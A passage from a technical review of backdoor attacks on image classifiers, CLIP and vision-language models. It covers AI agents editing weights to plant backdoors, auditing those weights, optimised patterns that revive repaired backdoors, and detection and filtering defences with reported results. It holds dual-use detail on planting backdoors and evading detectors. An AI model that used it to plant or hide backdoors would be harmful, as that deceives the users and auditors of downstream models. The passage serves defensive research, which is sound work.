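Three of the altered models check images for unsafe content, and the planted response was to call an unsafe image safe. The other two answer questions about text in images, and the planted response was the string "1337". For the moderation models, Dabholkar and colleagues calculated the ASR only from images that the altered model did not already call safe.

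| Altered model | Task | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | Content moderation | 93–98% |
| QwenGuard-3B | Content moderation | at least 98% |
| ShieldGemma-2-4B | Content moderation | at least 98% |
| PaliGemma-3B | Reading text | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Reading text | 78% on receipts, 96% on documents, 100% on photographs |

The attack on the moderation models also worked with safety policies that the agents had not seen. Clean performance changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But on one of the three moderation benchmarks, the original models scored only about 0.5, so there was little performance to lose. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the six editing runs on moderation models.

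Qwen2-VL's weaker result on receipts came mainly from their shape. The ASR was 100 per cent when a receipt's height was less than 1.5 times its width, but 55 per cent when it was two to three times the width. The second group made up 45 per cent of the dataset and accounted for about nine-tenths of the failures. The difference may arise because an image's proportions affect how it is resized.

Whenever the attack failed, the model still gave a corrupted version of the planted string instead of the correct answer. An attacker who wanted a particular false total on a tall receipt would often have failed, but one who only wanted to prevent a correct reading would have succeeded every time.

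Dabholkar and colleagues also tested whether quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, disables the backdoor. It sometimes does, but too unpredictably to rely on. In the QwenGuard model altered by Opus, 4-bit quantisation reduced the ASR from 100 per cent to zero, while 98 per cent of the model's ratings on clean images still matched those of the unaltered model at the same precision. This result is an exception to their conclusion that quantisation either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model. However, 8-bit quantisation made the same model unusable, and a backdoored ShieldGemma worked as before at both precisions. These tests used only 50 samples per model.

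### Auditing the altered weights

The same study tested whether an AI agent could find such edits. The agent could read a model's weights but not run the model. It had no clean copy for comparison and no example images or triggers. It had to label each model "edited", "unedited" or "undetermined". It flagged every backdoored model and labeled every clean one "unedited".

This is a much harder test than checking a model with a known trigger. It is also promising because the edits affected less than 0.03 per cent of each model's weights. According to the agent's notes, the altered models had a few layers with unusually large weights next to layers that looked normal. Some weights in the language model also pointed strongly towards particular output words, such as "Safe". Karayalçin and colleagues' weight test for classifiers relies on a similar sign.

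The sample was small, however. The paper doesn't give the number of models audited, but its main results cover seven successfully altered models. If the agent flagged all seven, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 65 per cent (the lower limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval). If the clean models were the five originals, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 45 per cent. Models altered by the same method also have similar traces, so detecting all seven is weaker evidence than detecting seven unrelated backdoors would be.

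The audit may work less well on backdoors planted through training, because the poisoned updates that Yang and colleagues studied had no unusually large components. The attacking agents also were not told to hide their edits from an auditor. BadVision's success against DECREE suggests that the detection rate could fall once attackers design their edits to evade the audit.

The agent looked for edits rather than harmful behaviour, so a flagged model is not necessarily malicious. Other researchers have edited weights directly to make a model better at mathematics, and the audit might flag such a model too. A useful next test would mix backdoored models with ones edited or fine-tuned for legitimate purposes.

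If a download is supposed to be an exact copy of a public model, a simpler check is to compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with the hash of the official release. Changing even one weight changes the hash. A new model or a modified version has no trusted original to compare against, so an audit of the weights could be most useful there.

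## Can an optimised patch set off a backdoor without the original trigger?

An optimised patch can probably set off a backdoor without the original trigger, at least in some image classifiers. In experiments on backdoored vision transformers, computed noise sometimes changed the activations in much the same way as the trigger did. Such cases are hard to recognise because the same kind of search also finds patterns that mislead models without a backdoor.

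### Three ways to reach the planted output

An optimised pattern is one that a program adjusts step by step until a model gives the desired output. If such a pattern makes a suspect model give the planted response, there are three possible explanations:

- The pattern activates the planted mechanism, so it causes the same internal signal as the trigger.
- The model has a backdoor, but the pattern reaches the planted output by another route.
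- The model is clean, and the pattern is an ordinary adversarial one.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backdoored classifier that labels a cat as a dog. The optimised pattern may have activated the backdoor or imitated features of real dogs. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) explains that the two are easy to confuse because a model treats both triggers and adversarial patterns as evidence for an output.

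The output alone can't separate these cases, but activations can help. Let *r* be the backdoor direction, the average change that the trigger causes in a layer's activations, and let *v* be the change that the optimised pattern causes in the same layer ℓ. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(v^\ell, r^\ell) = \frac{v^\ell \cdot r^\ell}{\lVert v^\ell\rVert\,\lVert r^\ell\rVert}$$

Suppose the backdoor direction is (4, 0). A pattern that changes the activations by (3, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it and probably uses the planted mechanism. A pattern that changes them by (0.5, 4) has a similarity of 0.12, so it probably works through a different mechanism, even if it produces the same label.

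The middle layers are the most informative. In the first layers, noise may resemble the trigger by accident. In the last layers, the backdoor direction partly represents the target label, so any pattern that produces that label will look somewhat similar to the trigger.

### Adversarial noise on backdoored vision transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues applied this test to the ViT-Base classifiers from their steering experiments. They generated the noise with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error:

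$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^{(k)}), y)\right)\right)$$

Here *y* is the current label, 𝓛 is the error and α is the step size. The operation Π keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit ε, which was 8 brightness levels. Any wrong label would increase the error, so the search did not target the planted label.

The researchers ran five steps on 3,200 clean images for each model and measured how the summary token changed. The table gives the average similarities for CIFAR-100 models with a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. The last column covers noise that led the same model to some other label.

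| Attack | Images given the planted label | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 6, other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 243 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| TrojanNN | 22 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| WaNet | 128 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.73 | −0.13 |
| BPP | 1,327 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.23 |

For WaNet and BPP, the similarity rises sharply at layer 6, but it rises much less, or not at all, when the noise leads to another label. This is good evidence that the noise often activated the planted mechanism. For BadNets and TrojanNN, which use static triggers, the similarity stays low until the last layers. That late rise probably reflects the label, so the noise seems to have produced the label without activating the planted mechanism.

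Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that PGD can exploit stealthy triggers because they are faint enough to imitate within the 8-level limit, whereas a pasted square changes its pixels far more. Stealth can't be the whole explanation, because SSBA also uses a faint trigger, yet on CIFAR-100 the noise produced its planted label for only 2 of the 3,200 images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the noise produced SSBA's label for 2,224 images at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent and 123 at 5 per cent. The trigger itself worked about 99 per cent of the time in both models, so the attack success rate (ASR) doesn't predict how easily PGD will find a backdoor.

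An average similarity can also combine images on which the noise worked in different ways. In the CIFAR-10 model with the WaNet backdoor and 10 per cent poisoned data, the noise caused the model to give 1,203 images the planted label. Their similarity at layer 7 averaged only 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The noise probably activated the backdoor for some of these images and produced the label in another way for others.

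Noise can suppress a backdoor's signal as well as produce one. In a second experiment, the researchers started from triggered images and ran 15 steps, and the resulting noise returned roughly a fifth to a half of the CIFAR-100 images to their original label. (For TrojanNN at the highest poisoning rate, the figure is 48 per cent in the main results but only 5 per cent when calculated from the appendix's image counts.) The change in the last layer was usually almost opposite to the backdoor direction, with similarities between −0.82 and −0.93 for every attack except TrojanNN.

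These similarities are correlations. A causal test would subtract the backdoor direction from a noisy image's activations and check whether the planted label disappears. The experiments also used faint noise over the whole image, whereas a small optimised patch with no limit on its strength could imitate a pasted square much more closely. The BadNets result therefore doesn't rule out an alternative patch trigger.

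### Does adversarial noise favour the planted label?

If noise tended to activate backdoors, a tester could look for the planted label by adding noise to many images and seeing which wrong label came up most often. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reported that adversarial examples mostly received the planted label on a backdoored classifier, but spread evenly over the wrong labels on a clean one.

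*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also reports that the internal features of these examples were close to those of triggered images, and speculates that both activate the same "backdoor neurons". The similarity is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because two images with the same predicted label often have similar features near the output anyway.

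Later results vary much more. The next table shows the share of clean images that received the planted label after PGD, calculated from Karayalçin and colleagues' image counts. The poisoning rate was 10 per cent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 19.6% | 7.6% | – |
| Blended | 19.5% | 0.2% | – |
| TrojanNN | 17.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| WaNet | 37.6% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
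| SSBA | 15.9% | 0.1% | 69.5% |
| BPP | 20.5% | 41.5% | – |
| Even spread over wrong labels | about 11% | about 1% | about 0.5% |

On CIFAR-10, every planted label appeared more often than it would if labels were spread evenly. On CIFAR-100, only BPP's planted label clearly stood out. The planted labels for BadNets and WaNet also exceeded the 1 per cent expected from an even spread, but the noise produced some unrelated labels about as often.

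Abad and colleagues found no drift towards the planted label on CIFAR-10. It was among the least common results in their ResNet-18 models, and for WaNet it appeared only 1.03 per cent of the time. They argue that untargeted noise crosses the nearest boundary between labels, which usually isn't the one created by the backdoor. Architecture can't explain the disagreement with the earlier papers, which also used convolutional networks. The WaNet backdoor was weak, with its trigger working on only 60 per cent of images, but the BadNets trigger worked on 97 per cent. A tester therefore can't treat an even spread of labels as evidence that a model is clean.

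### Reactivating a repaired model

A repair can stop the original trigger from working without removing the mechanism behind it. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) tested for this in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They repaired CIFAR-10 classifiers with six methods, then searched for a slight change to the original trigger that would make it work again. The same change had to work on many images and could alter each pixel by at most about 13 brightness levels.

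The average ASR rose from 17.0 per cent after repair to 93.9 per cent when the attacker could read the model's weights. It rose to 59.9 per cent when the attacker could only query the model. The researchers also ran the search on clean models, which is the most important control:

| Model and dataset | ASR on clean models | ASR on repaired models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
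| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% |
| Average | 61.7% | 79.3% |

Most of the effect on CIFAR-10 would have occurred without a backdoor. The averages also include repairs that had failed to remove the backdoor in the first place. One method left four of the seven backdoors fully active. For the four methods that reduced the original trigger's average ASR below 7 per cent, the search reached 92.2 per cent with access to the weights and 58.5 per cent with queries alone, compared with 85.0 and 57.0 per cent on clean models. The evidence for a surviving backdoor is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the gap was 31 percentage points.

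Zhu and colleagues also compared how the neurons most affected by the trigger behaved in the backdoored, repaired and clean models. They scored the repaired models from 0 (like the clean model) to 1 (like the backdoored one). Many scored high even though their ASR was low. In most cases, backdoors were easier to reactivate in models with higher scores.

The attack also worked on CLIP, where the adjusted triggers raised the average ASR from 26.8 to 80.5 per cent after the CleanCLIP repair. The comparison with clean models covers only the classifiers, so it is unclear how much of this increase depended on the backdoor. The test measured CLIP's own classifications, not a VLM's answers.

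Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, separated the explanations more carefully. They retrained repaired classifiers for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the planted label. The backdoor returned quickly, and the average attack success rate (ASR) reached about 82 to 85 per cent for two of the best repair methods. Clean models given the same training kept a low ASR, so the repaired ones must have retained something that made relearning easier.

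An attacker usually can't change a deployed model's weights, which retraining requires. Min and colleagues therefore trained a small network to change images in a way that would have the same effect as the retraining. Their first version also fooled clean models, so it was partly an ordinary adversarial attack. They then added a penalty for fooling a model that they had repaired using the real trigger and that served as a substitute for a clean one.

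With the penalty, the changes raised the ASR on repaired models by an average of 66 percentage points but had little effect on clean models or on images without the original trigger. This is the clearest evidence that an optimised pattern can revive a planted backdoor, but the pattern works only with the old trigger. Min and colleagues describe the attack as using only queries, but designing the changes requires a retrained copy of the repaired model or of a similar one. Changes designed for one repair method had an average ASR of 32.1 per cent on models repaired by other methods.

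Abad and colleagues did remove the original trigger. Their search rewards a pattern for two things, producing the planted label *y*ₜ and moving the features φ(*x*) along the backdoor direction *d*:

$$J(x) = -\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y_t) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x), d\rangle$$

CE is the classification error for the planted label, and β sets the weight of the second goal. The search computes a new pattern for each image. On CIFAR-10 classifiers that two repair methods had treated, these patterns succeeded 63 to 87 per cent of the time, while the original triggers had fallen to between 8 and 21 per cent. (The paper's introduction claims more than 90 per cent.)

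Those results don't establish that the patterns used the backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested the original triggers on clean models, where they had almost no effect, but did not report optimising a pattern for the same label on a clean model. Under their formal definition, any pattern that reliably produces the planted label counts as an "alternative trigger", including ordinary adversarial patterns. Rewarding movement along *d* makes it more likely that the patterns used the backdoor, but the researchers measured *d* just before the final classification, where it also contains evidence for the label itself.

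In the one related experiment on VLMs, Yang and colleagues retrained repaired versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on small amounts of poisoned data. After two older repair methods, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high ASR. ASR rose much more slowly after their own method, which removes unusual directions from the weight update. They compared the repaired models with an unrepaired model but not a clean one, so some of the increase may have been new learning. The experiment also changed the weights, so it doesn't show that an optimised image could reactivate a VLM's backdoor.

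### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion means searching for an input pattern that produces a suspected planted response. Neural Cleanse (2019) made this an optimisation problem for classifiers. It searches for a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which determines how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

$$A(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(f(A(x_n)),\,y\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

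The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first part of the objective rewards patterns that make the model assign label *y* to many images. The second part penalises large masks, and λ sets how strongly.

Without the size penalty, this search is almost the same as the one that produces an adversarial patch. A large enough pattern can usually produce any label, even in a clean model, so finding one is weak evidence of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the sizes of the masks for different labels. If nine labels each need about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 9, the tenth is suspicious. However, its mask could also be small because the model recognises that class from a small natural feature.

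The recovered pattern may differ from the real trigger. Abad and colleagues argue that this makes detection easier, because any pattern that activates the backdoor will do. But a pattern that reveals a backdoor may be too incomplete to remove it. Min and colleagues found that models repaired with patterns from a newer inversion method quickly relearned the backdoor, whereas models repaired with the real trigger resisted relearning it. In their main CIFAR-10 test, the models repaired with the real trigger had an average ASR of only 2.2 per cent after retraining.

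For a VLM, the search needs a suspected answer *y*\* of *T* tokens instead of a label. It then looks for a pattern that makes every token of that answer likely:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\big(y^{*}_t \mid y^{*}_{<t},\,A(x_n),\,q_n\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

A ten-class model needs ten searches, one for a patch that produces each class. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce about 3 × 10²² different five-token sequences, too many to search one by one. Some backdoors, such as those planted by Phantasia and BadVision, have no fixed answer to search for.

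Comparing mask sizes is also harder. A common refusal may need only a small pattern because the model already produces it easily, while an arbitrary web address may need a large one. The size needed to produce the same text in a clean model is therefore a fairer baseline than the size needed for a different text.

The search can also miss a backdoor if the mask can't represent its trigger. A small mask can represent a pasted square, but not a warp or a faint change across the image. Some newer methods look for a backdoor in the model's features instead of its pixels. Karayalçin and colleagues note that these methods usually search for sets of neurons, which suits transformers less well because a feature in the residual stream may not correspond to individual neurons.

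### Universal patterns on clean VLMs

A universal perturbation can make a clean VLM look as if it has a planted backdoor with a text trigger, at least to someone who sees only the questions and answers. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes AnyDoor (2024) as a "test-time backdoor". The attacker optimises one perturbation for all images. The model then gives the attacker's chosen answer when the question contains a particular phrase, and answers normally when it doesn't.

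X-Transfer (2025) optimises a universal perturbation against a changing selection of CLIP-type encoders, so that it also misleads other encoders and the VLMs built on them. If two VLMs respond to the same pattern, the cause may therefore be a weakness that their encoders share. It could also be a backdoor in a shared encoder, so comparing against a model with the same downloaded encoder won't show which it is.

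Finding a pattern that works does not prove that someone planted a backdoor, even if the pattern fails on a clean model. Adversarial patterns often work best on the model they were optimised for, so the pattern could fail on the clean model just because the search didn't include that model.

The better control is to repeat the search on a closely matched clean model, with the same target text, size limit and number of steps. A close match matters because clean models vary so much in susceptibility, as Liu and Zhang's tests on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 showed. If a much smaller or weaker pattern works on the suspect model than on the clean one, a backdoor becomes more likely. A tester who also has the original trigger, which is needed to calculate the backdoor direction, could then use cosine similarity to check whether the pattern uses the planted mechanism.

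## Can triggered images be detected and the planted response removed?

In published tests, defences can often detect triggered images and remove the planted response. On LLaVA-1.5, one method that works while the model is answering cut the attack success rate (ASR) from at least 92 per cent to less than 5 per cent for six attacks. The available defences depend on whether the defender has a single incoming image, the training data or only the finished model. Detectors also raise false alarms, which can far outnumber the real cases because triggered images are probably very rare.

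### Changing the picture and watching the answer

A trigger that works on any picture gives the same planted label even when the rest of the picture changes. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned this into a test for image classifiers. They blended each incoming image with *N* randomly chosen clean ones and ran the classifier on every blend. If *y*ₙᵢ is the probability of class *i* for blend *n*, the statistic is the average entropy:

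$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{ni}\log_2 y_{ni}$$

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a prediction. A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99-to-1 split has 0.08. When a clean 8 is blended with a 3, a digit classifier's prediction is uncertain, so the entropy is high. If the 8 carries a trigger, the classifier still assigns a high probability to the planted label, so the entropy is low. The defender calculates the entropy for known clean images and flags any new image whose entropy is below the 1st percentile of those values.

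The formula measures how confident each prediction is, not whether the predictions agree. If a classifier confidently gave every blend a different label, the image would look triggered. Comparing the labels as well would avoid this false alarm.

For each trigger, Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with 100 blends per image. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the test missed 1.85 per cent of digits with a nine-pixel square, although Gao and colleagues claim less than 1 per cent. It missed none of the triggered traffic signs or CIFAR-10 pictures. It also narrowly separated clean images from ones with a blended Hello Kitty cartoon. The lowest entropy for a clean image was 0.0035, and the highest for a triggered one was 0.0024.

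On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6. The test assumes the trigger works on every class, so it may miss a backdoor that responds only to certain classes. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how an attacker who controls training can also evade the test by training the model so that triggered and clean images have similar entropy.

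These experiments all used small classifiers. With a VLM, a tester could compare the written answers to several blends, but generating ten extra answers would take much more computation than ten extra labels. Blends of a clean image may all get the same answer to a yes-or-no question, which would cause false alarms. Phantasia's answers change with the picture, so they might go undetected. For attacks such as TrojVLM, a phrase that recurs in otherwise different captions would be a better sign than identical answers.

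### Dropping and shuffling parts of the image

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, developed a similar test for vision transformers. They divided each image into a grid of squares, which need not match the ViT patches, and either dropped some at random or shuffled them all. Over *T* trials, they counted how often the label changed:

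$$F(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[f(R_t(x)) \ne f(x)\right]$$

Here *R*ₜ is the random change in trial *t*. Dropping a few squares of the image rarely changes the label of a clean image, but it can remove a small trigger and restore the original label. If a trigger lies in one square of an 8 × 8 grid, dropping six squares at random removes it about 9 per cent of the time. Over 20 trials, the chance of removing it at least once is 86 per cent.

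Shuffling scrambles the objects in a clean image, so the label often changes, but a trigger blended over the whole image can still work when its pieces are rearranged. The method therefore flags an image if dropping changes its label unusually often or if shuffling changes it unusually rarely. Doan and colleagues set these thresholds at the 90th and 10th percentiles for clean images, respectively.

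On a standard ViT, the test caught 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 95 per cent of traffic-sign images with a pasted square, with false-alarm rates of 0.5 and 1.2 per cent respectively. On Tiny ImageNet, it caught 96 per cent but flagged 35 per cent of clean images. The text gives a false-alarm rate below 3 per cent for ViTs, which doesn't match the Tiny ImageNet rate. When the trigger was a faint reflection blended over the whole picture, the test caught 84 to 91 per cent of triggered images and flagged 4 to 17 per cent of clean ones.

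Dropping squares could cause more false alarms in a VLM, because many questions concern one small part of the picture. If a user asks about the text on a distant sign and the test drops the sign, the answer should change even if the image has no trigger.

### Comparing attention to the image and the question

In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a trigger makes a backdoored VLM attend unusually strongly to the image and less to the question, which they call "attention stealing". Their method, CleanSight, detects this shift inside the language model and then blocks the visual tokens that receive the most attention.

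Each layer has several attention heads, which calculate attention in parallel. For head *h* in layer ℓ, let α*ⱼ* be the attention that the model gives to token *j* as it prepares to write the next token. CleanSight calculates the ratio

$$S^{\ell,h} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_j^{\ell,h}}{\sum_{j \in \text{question}} \alpha_j^{\ell,h}}$$

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it uses layers 10 to 12, where information from the image begins to affect the processing of the text. With 32 heads per layer, that gives 96 ratios, which together form a vector *s*. CleanSight compares them with their averages μ and standard deviations σ over 200 clean examples:

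$$d(s) = \left\lVert \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2$$

If every ratio is one standard deviation from its average, *d* is √96, or about 9.8. If a trigger moves every ratio three standard deviations away, *d* is about 29.4. The method flags an image when its *d* exceeds the 99th percentile for the clean examples. Because the formula squares the differences, unusually low attention to the image also increases *d*.

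After flagging an image, CleanSight finds every visual token that received more than a set amount of attention from at least one head in layer 12. It then keeps later layers from using those tokens. Intervening after layer 12 is early enough because, in the researchers' analysis, the planted response overtook the correct answer only in layers 24 to 32.

CleanSight reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to at most 4.7 per cent across six attacks and four datasets. The attacks included pasted squares, a blended cartoon, warping and sample-specific noise. CleanSight also cut the ASR to zero for all three attacks tested on each of Qwen2-VL, InstructBLIP and a larger LLaVA. Performance on clean images usually changed little, with exceptions such as VLOOD on Flickr8k, where the captioning score fell from 104.2 to 85.9.

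The supplement to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* reports that, in the standard set-up, CleanSight caught every triggered image for three attacks and wrongly flagged 2 to 5 per cent of clean ones. A 99th-percentile threshold should flag about 1 per cent of clean images. The higher rate is unsurprising, because the threshold was set using 200 clean examples, only two of which lie above it, and the same examples supplied the averages and standard deviations.

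False alarms make answers about clean images less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues pruned every image, whether or not the detector had flagged it, scores on clean visual questions fell by about 9 to 14 points. If only 4 per cent of clean images suffer this loss, the average falls by about half a point, so a noticeable loss for a few users barely shows in the clean-utility scores.

CleanSight may also be less selective than described. The main experiments used a pruning threshold of 0.0001. If attention were spread evenly over some 600 tokens, each would receive about 0.0017, so even tokens with far less than an equal share could exceed the threshold. The method may therefore remove much of the image, including many tokens outside the trigger.

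In a control experiment that supports this conclusion, Zhang and colleagues removed 90 per cent of visual tokens at random, and the pasted square still had an ASR of 100 per cent. A 30-pixel square in the corner of the model's input covers parts of nine ViT patches. Random removal would delete all nine tokens in about 39 per cent of images, so the trigger's influence must often have survived in other tokens. Knowing how many tokens CleanSight removes would help explain why its pruning works so much better than random removal.

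### Low poisoning rates and attackers who know the method

The main tests poisoned half of the 3,000 training examples, which could have made the backdoors unusually easy to detect. According to the supplement, CleanSight also worked when only 30 examples (1 per cent) carried the trigger. The attack success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero for the pasted square and from 87.5 to 2.7 per cent for the blended cartoon.

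Zhang and colleagues' square worked before the defence, which also qualifies the result in *BackdoorVLM*, where a noise square of the same size had almost no effect at a 1 per cent poisoning rate. They kept their square in the top left corner and trained on one task, whereas *BackdoorVLM* moved its square around and mixed several tasks. A fixed position or a simpler task can evidently make up for a low poisoning rate.

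The researchers then tried three ways of training a backdoor to evade CleanSight, including one that kept the attention ratios close to normal. The highest attack success rate with CleanSight in use was 7.4 per cent. They conclude that a backdoor can't fully hide the change in attention and still work.

Detection based on attention may miss three kinds of attack. *PASTA* kept a classifier's attention maps almost unchanged while its trigger still worked nearly every time. An altered token can also pass on different information without receiving more attention. Finally, an attacker can change the vision encoder, which CleanSight's threat model excludes. BadVision does this to give the language model features like those of an ordinary picture, so the model's attention might look normal.

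### When triggered images are rare

Suppose one image in 100,000 has a trigger. A detector catches 99 per cent of triggered images and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of clean ones. Among 100,000 images, it should produce

$$0.99 \times 1 = 0.99 \text{ true alarms}, \qquad 0.01 \times 99{,}999 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ false alarms}$$

That is about 1,000 false alarms for each true one, so a flagged image has about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a trigger. At CleanSight's typical false-alarm rate of 4 per cent, there would be about 4,000 false alarms for each true one. Catching all triggered images instead of 99 per cent of them would hardly change the ratio.

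A detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 to raise roughly one false alarm for every true one. Experiments of the usual size can't establish such a low rate. Even if a detector raises no false alarms on 2,000 clean images, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is 0.15 per cent, or 150 false alarms per 100,000 images.

Most services could not accept refusing 1,000 legitimate images to stop one attack, but they might tolerate giving those images a slightly worse answer or a second automatic check. If the second check also had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about ten false alarms would remain for each true one. In practice, an unusual picture could confuse both checks. Repeated alarms from one account would be stronger evidence of an attack than a single alarm, because an attacker may use the trigger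 many times.

### Finding poisoned examples in CLIP's training data

A defender who has the training data can remove suspicious examples and train again. False alarms matter less here, since a large dataset can lose many clean examples without much harm.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that poisoned images stand out in CLIP's feature space because training gives images with the same trigger similar features and places them far from ordinary images. At a poisoning rate of 0.01 per cent, a random batch of 2,048 images usually contains at most one poisoned image, so its nearest neighbours are distant, clean images.

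Let *D*(*q*) be the distance from image *q* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. One of the tests, called SLOF, compares this distance with the same distance for each neighbour *o*:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \text{neighbours}} \frac{D(q)}{D(o)}$$

With *k* = 16, an image scores 3 if its sixteenth-nearest neighbour is 0.9 away and its neighbours are each 0.3 from their own sixteenth-nearest neighbour. An ordinary image scores about 1. A refined version called DAO raises each ratio to a power estimated from the surrounding data. The simplest test uses *D*(*q*) alone.

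The table shows the share of clean images each test flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the poisoned ones.

| Trigger | ResNet-50, DAO | ViT-B/16, DAO | ViT-B/16, distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel checkerboard square | 0.28% | 30.33% | 6.23% |
| Blended cartoon | 0.03% | 71.68% | 0.07% |
| Warping | 0.32% | 32.54% | 4.83% |
| Checkerboard square, correct captions | 11.45% | 79.76% | 84.17% |

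The method works much better with ResNet-50 than with a vision transformer, the kind of encoder most VLMs use. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest finding the poisoned images with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the cleaned data. Poisoned images with correct captions are harder to find with either encoder.

To test the filter as a defence, the researchers removed the 10 per cent of examples with the highest DAO scores and trained a new ResNet-50 model. The checkerboard trigger's ASR fell from 100 per cent to zero, and the blended cartoon's fell from 75.9 to 0.6 per cent. A photo-filter trigger still worked 9.6 per cent of the time. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most 1 percentage point, but it was only about 17 per cent to begin with, so it is uncertain how much filtering would reduce the accuracy of a full-strength CLIP model.

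At a poisoning rate of 0.01 per cent, removing a tenth of the dataset discards about 1,000 clean examples for every poisoned one. The ratio is the same as in the base-rate example, but the errors do much less harm here. The paper's figure of 15 minutes to scan a dataset leaves out the time needed to first train a model on the suspect data, which is about 100 GPU-hours. Training the replacement model takes a similar amount.

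The scan also found what may be an accidental backdoor. Nearly identical pictures of birthday candles, all with the same caption, appeared 798 times in the public dataset. A pattern the researchers optimised from one of these pictures made a public CLIP model match 98.9 per cent of test images to that caption.

As a control, they searched their own model for patterns that would produce "great white shark" and reached only 45.4 and 13.1 per cent, compared with 92.4 per cent for the birthday cake. This comparison exaggerates how unusual the cake pattern is, because the shark searches started from random pixels while the cake search started from a real cake picture.

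### Filtering the data used to fine-tune a VLM

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that a defender can check every example with the VLM itself. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang et al., 2025) presents a filter called BYE that needs no known clean examples. The defender fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, which plants any backdoor, and then runs the tuned model on the same examples.

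For each example, BYE measures how the model distributes its attention over the visual tokens when it writes the first token of its answer. If *a*ₜ is the share that goes to visual token *t*, averaged over the heads, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{t=1}^{576} a_t \log a_t$$

Attention that settles on a trigger gives a low value. BYE looks for layers in which the entropies form two separate groups. It fits two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and keeps a layer if

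$$\frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}} \ge 2$$

It then averages the entropies over those layers, separates the examples into two groups again and removes the group with lower entropy. The defender fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. Requiring well-separated groups matters because one can fit two curves to any dataset, including a clean one.

Rong and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of the examples with a black square whose sides were a sixteenth of the image's shorter side. On LLaVA-1.5, their filter, BYE, cut the attack success rate on four datasets from 83–100 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent. Scores on clean inputs rose on two datasets and fell by at most 2.1 points on the others. In the science-question dataset, BYE caught about 589 of 622 poisoned examples and removed about seven clean ones.

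On InternVL2.5, another open VLM, an ASR of 7 to 12 per cent remained. The poisoned examples that the filter missed don't fully explain this. On a dataset of satellite images, it missed only about two of 1,000 poisoned examples, yet the ASR was still 7.2 per cent. On LLaVA-1.5, it missed about 136 poisoned examples in a set of diagram questions, but the ASR was zero. Measuring the ASR of a model fine-tuned only on clean data would show whether something other than the backdoor causes part of InternVL2.5's remaining ASR.

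### Why local triggers are easier to find by attention

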